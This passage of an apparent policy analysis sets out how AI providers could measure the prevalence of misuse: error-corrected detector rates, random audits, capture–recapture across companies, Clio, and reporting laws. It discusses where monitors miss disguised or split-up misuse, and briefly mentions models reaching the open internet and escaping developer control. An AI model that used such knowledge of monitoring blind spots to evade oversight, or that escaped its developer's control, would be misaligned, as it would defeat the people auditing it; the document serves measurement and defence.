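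This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, where the same two kinds of error occur.

In the example with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the detector flags 10,552 of a million conversations, or 1.0552%. The formula gives (1.0552 − 1) / (56.2 − 1), which is 0.1%, the correct answer. But almost all the flagged conversations are false alarms, so the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the provider assumes a false-positive rate of 1% but the actual rate is slightly different. The true prevalence is 0.1% in every row.

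| Real false-positive rate | Flagged share | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.955% | −0.08% |
| 0.95% | 1.005% | 0.0095% |
| 1.00% | 1.055% | 0.10% |
| 1.10% | 1.155% | 0.28% |

If the real rate is 0.95%, the estimate is about ten times too low, and if it is 1.1%, the estimate is nearly three times too high. At 0.9% the estimate is negative, so the provider can at least tell that something is wrong.

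In practice, a provider has to estimate the detector's error rates from a calibration set of conversations that people have already labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, and a way to divide the labelling between positive and negative examples to make the interval narrower. When misuse is rare, most of the labelling should go to innocent conversations, because uncertainty about the false-positive rate contributes most to the interval's width.

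Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 152,000 innocent conversations, and the table shows that an error of that size would still ruin the estimate. Estimating the prevalence to within a fifth of its true value would take about 3.1 million. Reviewers who never made mistakes could reach the same precision by reading about 96,000 randomly chosen conversations and counting the misuse. At this prevalence, the correction therefore takes far more labelling than it saves, unless the provider first finds a detector with far fewer false positives.

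The formula divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this gap is small. For the borrowed detector the gap is 0.552, so an error in the false-positive rate produces an error 1.8 times as large in the estimate of misuse. A detector that caught 5% of misuse at the same false-positive rate would have a gap of 0.04 and would multiply the error by 25.

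Errors in the assumed sensitivity distort the estimate less. If the provider assumed the detector caught 56.2% of misuse but it really caught 28%, the estimate would be about half the true value. This error is harder to discover, however, because any test of sensitivity misses the users who hide best.

The image-sharing company Pinterest uses this reasoning to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, based on a daily sample labeled by a language model. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives. It publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the Rogan–Gladen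 formula when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example above, the false-positive rate is 95% of the flagged share, well above that threshold.

Dobi and colleagues also conclude that labelling errors inflate the measured prevalence of rare violations, so they treat sudden rises as suspect. Staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the ones that most affect the result to experts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents handling transactions, warns instead that any rate above zero from an insensitive detector is a large undercount.

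Whether the flagged share is too high or too low depends on how common the misuse is. For the borrowed detector and a prevalence of 0.1%, missed cases and false positives cancel out at a false-positive rate of about 0.044%, or one innocent conversation in 2,300. Below that rate the flagged share is too low, and above it the flagged share is too high. *Catching One in Five* describes a detector that flags one case in ten, and an undercount is likely in that example. For misuse that occurs in one conversation in a thousand or fewer, the flagged share is more likely to be too high, even though the detector misses many real cases.

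*Catching One in Five* is more clearly right about what happens when the detector flags nothing, as it did in one batch. The formula then gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the detector's sensitivity, so a detector that misses almost all misuse produces the same answer as one that misses none.

### What it means to find nothing

Finding no misuse is more informative when people have carefully read a random sample of conversations. If a share *p* of all conversations is misuse, the chance that *n* random ones include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a provider that reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no misuse can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below 1 in 1,000. If its reviewers recognise only 56.2% of the misuse they read, the limit rises to 5.3/*n*, or about 1 in 560.

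Anthropic had to interpret a result of this kind in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so finding the affected conversations required going back to the raw transcripts. These details come from the company's August risk report, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

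Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served good or harmful ends, but no clearly concerning misuse.

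The formula assumes that the reviewers miss nothing, but here a language model decided what the human reviewers saw. Putting 133 million into the formula therefore doesn't show that misuse was rarer than one exchange in 44 million. How much misuse the result rules out depends on how sensitive the model was. If it had a 56.2% chance of catching each misuse transcript, it would be unlikely to miss as many as four (0.438⁴ ≈ 0.04). If it had a 1% chance, it could have missed nearly 300. Both figures assume that the model makes each decision independently. If a contractor found a harmless-sounding way to ask and used it a hundred times, the model might have missed all hundred.

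The small number of flags is a reason to doubt the screen's sensitivity. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have flagged more than 13,000 transcripts even if each one contained 100 exchanges. It flagged fewer than a tenth of that, and most of those came from people whose job was to ask such questions. So its false-positive rate must have been very low. Detectors usually achieve that by missing more real cases, as the fine-tuning auditor did when the researchers allowed it no false alarms. Sonnet 5 may be good enough to avoid much of this loss, but that needs testing. Anthropic could easily test it using the red-teaming exercises, by checking what share of the known attempts to get help with biological weapons the screen had flagged. The Next Web doesn't report that share.

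A malicious contractor could also have hidden most easily among the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic itself wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 34 concerning ones in the full set. Reading the other 348 would have settled the question with little effort.

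The screen also covered only what people typed. A harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer would have passed.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review supports part of that conclusion. If hundreds of contractors had openly asked for help with a weapon, the screen would almost certainly have flagged some of them, and they would have turned up among the 62 unless they were red-teamers. But the review can't rule out that a few careful people disguised their questions or spread them over many conversations, and for biological weapons, a few people are the main worry.

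The Next Web does not mention random sampling of the unflagged traffic either, though sampling would have been of limited help. Reading 3,000 random exchanges without finding misuse would put its prevalence below 1 in 1,000, which in this case could still mean up to 133,000 exchanges involving misuse. Sampling would also be unlikely to find a single bad actor. Anthropic would have to check 47,500 of 50,000 contractors to have a 95% chance of including a particular one. Sampling is a good way to estimate the extent of common misuse, but a provider looking for a very rare and dangerous user needs a sensitive detector and a good idea of what to look for.

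Anthropic also wrote that discovering the gap had made it think other similar gaps were more likely. Mowshowitz considers this the right thing to worry about. No estimate from monitored traffic includes traffic that the company doesn't know it has failed to monitor.

### Telling more misuse from more searching

Most published figures on misuse are counts of cases that somebody found. Such a count is the product of two numbers:

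recorded cases = true cases × chance of detection

Suppose 10,000 of a provider's conversations in one year are misuse, and its investigators find 300 of them. The next year they find 600. Misuse may have doubled while they still found 3% of it, stayed the same while they found 6%, or fallen by half while they found 12%. Investigators can't tell which from the count alone. The same problem affects the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of Anthropic's banned accounts that scored as medium risk or higher.

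Detection effort changes often, and sometimes suddenly. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to NCMEC, the American organisation that collects them. Most came from comparing files with a database of known abuse images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Without that classifier the total would have been 13% lower, even though the amount of abuse would have been the same. Anthropic (2026) also reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That count also depends on its detectors, and not all of the bans were for misuse, since some were for using accounts from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

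A count for a given month can also rise long afterwards if someone searches again. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company did not find one January incident until August. These incidents were failures to control models, not misuse, but a count of misuse depends on the amount of searching in the same way.

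To separate the two causes, a provider can read a random sample of the same size in each period and apply the same definition of misuse. The investigators' skill then doesn't affect which conversations are in the sample. In the example above, a sample of 235,000 conversations from the first year should contain about 24 cases of misuse. If the second year's sample contains about 47, misuse has doubled. If it contains about 24 again, the investigators have become better at finding misuse. Reviewers' standards can also drift, so they should read the old and new samples together, without knowing which is which.

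The sample has to be that large because misuse is rare. To detect a change from prevalence *p*₁ to *p*₂ with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the provider needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations in each period. The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the chance of success. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, *n* is about 235,000. At one minute per conversation, that is around 3,900 hours of reading, or two people working full time for a year. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 1,000, about 23,500 conversations are enough.

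These figures assume perfect reviewers. If the reviewers recognise only 56.2% of misuse but never raise a false alarm, the first figure rises to about 419,000. Using the borrowed detector instead of reviewers would raise it to about 51 million, because a doubling of misuse would increase the flagged share only from 1.0055% to 1.0110%. A provider could easily scan that many conversations, but if the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.0055% between the two periods, perhaps because customers had started asking about a new subject, the result would look just like a doubling of misuse.

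Reviewers can save some of this work by reading more of the conversations that are likely to be misuse, if they correct for this afterwards. Pinterest uses a risk score to make some items more likely to enter the sample, then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Because the score affects only the chance of selection, the estimates stay comparable when the company changes its enforcement rules.

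Suppose a provider has ten million conversations and its detector has flagged 100,000 of them. Reviewers read one in ten of the flagged conversations and find 40 cases, which stand for 400. They also read 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and find one case, which stands for 990. The estimate is 1,390 cases, but it would have been 400 without that one unflagged case. Weighting the cases this way saves a lot of reading among the flagged conversations, but it doesn't make the misuse that the detector misses any easier to count.

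Pinterest has run its system daily for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues found that measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so complaints are a poor substitute for sampling. Using a language model to label the sample also made labeling more than ten times cheaper. Chatbot misuse is harder to label than a Pinterest post, though, because it depends on the user's intent. Even a perfectly random sample may therefore measure only how common suspicious conversations are.

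### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture needs no sample of the traffic. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method works with lists of malicious operations from two organisations, as long as each found its cases independently.

Suppose company A finds 60 operations and company B finds 40, with 12 on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 60, or 20%. If B finds 20% of all operations, its 40 cases imply a total of 200. In general:

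total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) / cases found by both

The two companies know of 88 operations between them, and the method suggests that they have missed another 112, for a total of 200. Because the lists are so short, this estimate is rough even if everything else is right. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 115 to 285.

Now suppose A sends B its leads, and B's investigators spend some of their search time following them. They still find 40 operations, but 24 of them are now on A's list. The estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 24, or 100, although the actual number of operations hasn't changed. If B followed the leads in addition to its usual work and found 52 operations, the estimate would be 130, which is still much too low. The formula treats every shared case as evidence that the companies' searches cover most of what exists, but B found many of these cases because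 A told it about them.

AI companies exchange leads, and they should, because it helps them stop attackers sooner. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic shared information about the misuse described in its September report with government authorities and industry partners. An estimate based on how many operations appear in more than one company's reports would therefore overstate how much of the misuse the companies have found. To use the method properly, the companies would have to record where each case came from and compare only the lists they had before exchanging any leads.

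Keeping the searches separate does not remove every source of bias. Some operations are easier to find than others, and both companies tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 50 careless operations, of which each company finds 80%, and 150 careful ones, of which each finds 10%. Each company finds 55 operations, and about 33 of these are found by both. The method then gives an estimate of about 90 operations, when the true number is 200.

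Other problems push the estimate up. An operation that uses only A's model can't appear in B's logs, which reduces the overlap. The companies may also fail to notice that two cases with different code names involve the same group. If they recognised only 6 of the 12 shared operations in the first example, they would estimate 400. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the lists whether they had. The estimate also leaves out attackers who use only open-weight models on their own machines.

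## What regular, repeated measurement would require

To show whether misuse is growing, a provider would have to publish a series of comparable estimates, with enough detail about how it made them for outsiders to judge whether a change in the figures reflects a change in misuse. No AI company yet publishes such a series, although several of the parts needed for one already exist.

### Why a single audit goes out of date

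*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for continuous audits, which follow a system over time. It argued that snapshot audits, which take place once or at intervals, cannot give meaningful assurance about language models on their own, because the models turn out to have abilities nobody planned and some keep learning from new data.

The point about learning applies less to misuse, since the weights of a released model usually stay fixed, but its users and their methods change. Forum members took up Claude for coding on a large scale in early 2026, which alone would have made an audit from the previous autumn out of date. Even a quarterly count is a series of snapshots by Mökander and colleagues' definition. It can show a trend, but a provider also needs detectors that run continuously, because a dangerous user may come and go between two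 counts.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views for the US standards agency NIST. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They include misuse in their definition of security monitoring, but the only barrier they list specifically under security is that deceptive behaviour by AI systems is hard to detect.

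Elsewhere in the report, workshop participants described the gaps that matter most for misuse. They complained that many organisations do not check whether people break their terms of service, that companies share too little information, and that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". One observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Participants also asked how often monitoring should take place, which the report does not answer. Rao and colleagues set out to document such problems, so they do not propose a way to count misuse.

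### Definitions that can change without breaking the series

Comparing counts over time requires a fixed definition, but attackers' methods change. Version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, which Guru and colleagues used, has no entries for an agent that runs an attack on its own. If MITRE adds them, analysts will start recording this behaviour, and its count will rise from zero even if attackers do nothing new.

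MITRE already numbers its versions. A misuse series should do the same for its definitions, and when a definition changes, analysts should apply both the old and new versions to the same quarter's sample. If they find 40 cases under the old definition and 52 under the new one, they can attribute the extra 12 to the change in definition and compare the 40 with earlier quarters. Analysts should also record whether a person or a model chose each step, or that they could not tell, without waiting for MITRE to make this distinction.

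Companies do not share a definition of misuse, so one company could count ambiguous cases like Anthropic's five biology investigations while another leaves them out. If companies published separate counts for clear harmful intent, ambiguous purpose, and rule-breaking with no sign of intended harm, readers could apply whichever definition they prefer.

### Denominators

To turn counts of banned accounts or flagged conversations into rates, readers need the total numbers of active accounts, conversations and agent sessions, preferably for each product.

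*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper about Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, acknowledges that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data. Rounding the totals would remove much of this difficulty. Rounding to two significant figures changes a total by at most about 5%, and the uncertainty in any count of misuse will be much larger than that.

Providers should also publish the share of traffic they could not examine. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider keeps no content. If these customers grow from a tenth of the traffic to a third, the misuse rate in the rest may fall only because some attackers have moved to accounts the provider cannot examine.

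### A random audit apart from enforcement

Anthropic came close to a random audit in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then grouped the conversations by subject and compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

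The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic could not have found the missed conversations by reviewing only those its classifiers had flagged.

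The exercise did not measure misuse, though, because it treated one model's scores as the truth, covered everything the company's rules prohibit, and produced no published rate. A proper audit needs human reviewers to label the sample, and they should not belong to the team that runs the detectors, because that team has an interest in finding that its detectors missed little. The sample size should not depend on what the enforcement team is pursuing that month. A reviewer who finds an urgent threat should record the label before passing the case on.

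### A fixed schedule

OpenAI's threat reports appeared at irregular intervals of one to four months between February 2024 and June 2025, according to the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months. A flexible schedule suits reports on individual cases, but it lets a company choose which months to compare. Fixed calendar quarters would remove that choice. Providers can still run extra studies when they launch a product, provided they keep the results out of the regular series. Anthropic did this kind of extra study after giving Claude control of a computer desktop in October 2024.

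A new public model may attract different misuse, so a quarter that includes a major release needs separate figures for before and after the release. In a 2026 pilot that gave outside researchers access to usage data, Anthropic chose a sampling period that straddled a release so that one of the groups could compare the two periods.

A provider may also replace the model that labels the conversations. Suppose the old model finds 24 cases of misuse in one quarter, and its replacement finds 36 in the next. Misuse may have risen by half, or the new model may be better at recognising it. The provider could find out which by also running the old model on the second quarter's sample. If it again finds 24, the increase comes from the change of model. This check would require keeping retired models available, but not storing old conversations.

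### How Clio works and what it misses

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, summarises conversations in bulk so analysts can look for unexpected patterns without reading the conversations themselves.

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these to sort the conversations into groups.
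3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups from broad subjects to narrow tasks, and analysts browse them on a map.

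Tamkin and colleagues tested how well Clio sorts conversations, using 19,476 invented ones whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices.

The third step protects users, but it also removes the rarest misuse. One person designing a weapon would not form a large enough group, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Clio also cannot establish what a user intended, follow a task split among several companies' models, or show what happened after the conversation.

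When Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, it therefore runs Clio without the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This version is more intrusive than the one that produces publishable statistics. One search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators established that the accounts were working together and removed them.

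The statistics can also overstate misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour descriptions that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option, and advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that lack one. Clio is therefore best at suggesting kinds of misuse that the current definitions leave out, which reviewers can then count in a random sample.

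### Access for independent auditors

Mökander and colleagues argued that outside audits are necessary because internal auditors may collude with the people they examine, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. They also described three levels of access. At the lowest level, auditors have only public information. At the middle level, they can examine the model. At the highest, they have everything the developer has, including records of how the model works and actual user inputs. An audit of misuse needs some of this highest-level access because the evidence is in the conversations.

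Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that fell well short of regular, repeated measurement. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic drew the samples, ran and paid for the analysis, and gave the groups only summaries. It could review the findings for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that could help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish unflattering results. The pilot is a gain for independent research, and Anthropic believes it is the first arrangement of its kind.

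However, none of the three studies was about misuse, and the arrangement would not suit one that was. Anthropic removed or edited descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. In the Stanford study, these changes affected 4.28% of conversations, more than forty times a misuse rate of one in a thousand. The company told the researchers what it had changed and why, but a misuse auditor would need to see the removed material. The samples also left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its API, so they missed places where stolen keys and resold access turn up.

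An auditor would have to draw the sample, read original conversations in a secure room, and check that the logs are complete. The last check matters because Anthropic went almost a year without noticing that logging was off on its contractors' platforms. The auditor could also send known examples of misuse through the system from test accounts and record how many the detectors caught. No provider has publicly given an outside auditor this combination of powers.

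### What companies share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main arrangement for sharing information between AI companies. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and sharing began as a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may exchange information on weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security.

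According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and the Forum had used shared information to build test datasets on biological and cyber risks. The Forum planned to bring in other leading AI companies next. The list of six companies does not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

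The agreement is of limited use for measuring misuse. It defines threats as attacks on a model, meaning attempts to gain access to it or manipulate it, so a gang that uses ordinary requests to write romance scams fits none of the three categories. The nine purposes include building profiles of threat actors but not estimating how common misuse is, though "safety research" might cover that. To estimate a total from the overlap between their lists, the companies would also have to deposit the lists with a neutral body before exchanging leads.

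A new standards body might take this on. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, September 2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch one by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Writing common definitions of misuse would be a suitable early task. The body's figures would still need an outside check, because the companies it measured would also be its founders.

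### Measurement outside the providers

None of this covers misuse of open-weight models on private machines. Researchers can find some of it with honeypots, searches of forums and marketplaces, and surveys of victims, but most of these efforts have been one-off studies. GPTracker is an exception because it searched OpenAI's GPT Store repeatedly, and researchers could search a fixed list of forums and model-hosting sites in the same way for years. Researchers running honeypots would have to keep some unchanged for comparison and add new ones as agents learn to recognise the old ones.

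Companies that investigate break-ins could contribute with very little extra work. At the end of each case, an investigator would record whether they had found direct evidence that a model was used (such as its logs), had inferred it from the style of the code, had only the attacker's word for it, had found no sign of it, or had not checked. These answers could reach the public through Verizon, which already collects incident data from such companies. The share of cases with direct evidence would be a minimum for the share of these cases that involved a model, and the last category would show how often nobody had checked. Police forces could add a similar question to complaint forms, though victims often won't know the answer.

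### Laboratory tests built from real cases

Most laboratory tests start from what experts think attackers will do. Each quarter, testers could instead take cases from the random audit, remove the names and operational details, and rebuild them as tasks. A test based on the network of dating apps, for example, would check whether a monitor notices fraud across thousands of innocent-looking conversations. Testing whether a model refuses a single harmful request would not measure this, because no one conversation looks harmful.

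Running the rebuilt tasks on the current model, its predecessor and the best open-weight model would show what the new model adds. If a free model from last year performs the tasks equally well, banning the user may have hindered one gang without making the crime much harder. Before each release, testers should also write down which kinds of misuse they expect to increase, then compare their predictions with the audit two quarters later. Nobody yet knows how well laboratory results predict misuse, because nobody has collected both in a form that allows comparison.

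Detectors catch only some misuse, so tests built from detected cases will miss what the detectors miss. Some tests should therefore continue to cover dangers that nobody has yet observed, especially biological weapons.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths, serious damage to people's health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

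California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires any developer of a frontier model to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If there is an imminent risk of death or injury, the developer must notify the authorities sooner (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services.

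The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The National Law Review says the public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, the first due by 1 January 2027. It puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

Both laws should help governments respond to disasters, but their reports won't show how common misuse is, because most misuse falls below the reporting thresholds. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A gang that used a model to steal $1,000 from each of 100,000 people would have taken $100 million, a tenth of the damage threshold. Critical safety incidents also include some that aren't misuse, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone.

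Incident reports also have no denominator, and their number depends on how hard companies search and how broadly their lawyers read the definition. Lowering the threshold would bring in more cases, but a company that didn't look for incidents would still have none to report.

### Objections

The most serious objection to auditing misuse is that it puts innocent people under surveillance. Since misuse is rare, nearly every conversation in a random sample will come from someone who has done nothing wrong. Providers' classifiers already scan most traffic, but people are right to mind more when a stranger reads what they wrote about an illness or a divorce.

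Sampling reduces this intrusion but does not end it. If a provider handles a billion conversations a quarter, a sample of 250,000 includes one in 4,000. Software can remove names before anyone reads the conversations, reviewers can work where they cannot copy anything, and the provider can delete the sample after the audit. Summaries carry some risk too. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published data and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio and found that it can still leak private information despite its layers of protection. Providers should therefore tell users that the audit exists and publish totals instead of descriptions wherever totals are enough.

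Companies have a different worry. A provider that searches thoroughly for misuse will report more of it than a rival that doesn't, and may face bad headlines, lawsuits and fines as a result. The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will share less information if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to obey any reporting rules, so they have an interest in narrow ones, but the incentive it describes is real.

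A common random audit removes some of the penalty for searching harder, because extra searching by a company doesn't raise the audit's result. Legislators could also prevent anyone from using the estimate by itself as proof of wrongdoing, while punishing companies that falsify it or ignore a danger they have found. They should not set a target rate, because a company could meet it by deciding that ambiguous cases don't count. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once it is made a target.

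A large provider could easily afford to measure misuse every quarter. Detecting a doubling from one to two cases in 10,000 would take about eight full-time reviewers each quarter, at a minute per conversation. Agent sessions take much longer to read, so the true number might be several times that. A small provider could not afford this many reviewers, and should be able to use a smaller sample and report a wider margin of error. The pilot suggests that privacy checks may be the slowest part. Anthropic found its programme slow and demanding to run even though the three groups never saw a conversation.

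Finally, detailed reports could teach attackers. Most figures in a quarterly measurement pose little danger, because knowing that 0.02% of conversations involved fraud doesn't help a criminal. A good starting point for case descriptions is Anthropic's rule in the pilot, which was to publish what people attempted but withhold how they got around the safeguards. The provider should still give the withheld details to the auditor and to other companies that can fix the weakness, so that secrecy doesn't also protect the provider from criticism.

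### A specification for a quarterly measurement

Each provider would carry out the work below unless the table names someone else.

| Part | What to do every quarter |
|---|---|
| Timing | Cover a calendar quarter and publish within 60 days, on a date announced a year ahead. Update the previous four quarters with cases found since. |
| Definitions | Publish them with a version number. Count clear harmful intent, ambiguous purpose and other rule-breaking separately. After a change, count one quarter under both versions. |
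| Denominators | Give active accounts, conversations and agent sessions for each product, to two significant figures, and the share of traffic that nobody could examine. |
| Random sample | Let the auditor draw it from all retained traffic, business customers included. Have reviewers outside the enforcement team label it. Publish the rate with its margin of error. |
| Detection effort | Report flags, bans and hours of investigation, and the share of the auditor's planted cases that the detectors caught. |
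| Model changes | Give separate figures for before and after a major release. Run the old and new labelling models on the same sample. |
| New kinds of misuse | Search grouped summaries for patterns that the definitions leave out, and consider them for the next version. |
| Independent check | The auditor confirms that the logs are complete, relabels part of the sample and publishes how often the labels disagreed. |
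| Other companies | Deposit a dated list of operations with a neutral body before exchanging leads. The body estimates how many operations all the companies missed. |
| Outside providers | Public researchers repeat the same decoys, forum searches and victim survey. Incident investigators record what evidence they found of a model. |
| Laboratory tests | Independent testers rebuild at least ten audited cases, and run them on the current model, its predecessor and the best open-weight model. |
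| Restricted material | Keep personal data and methods of evading safeguards out of the public report. Give the auditor both, and other companies only the methods. |
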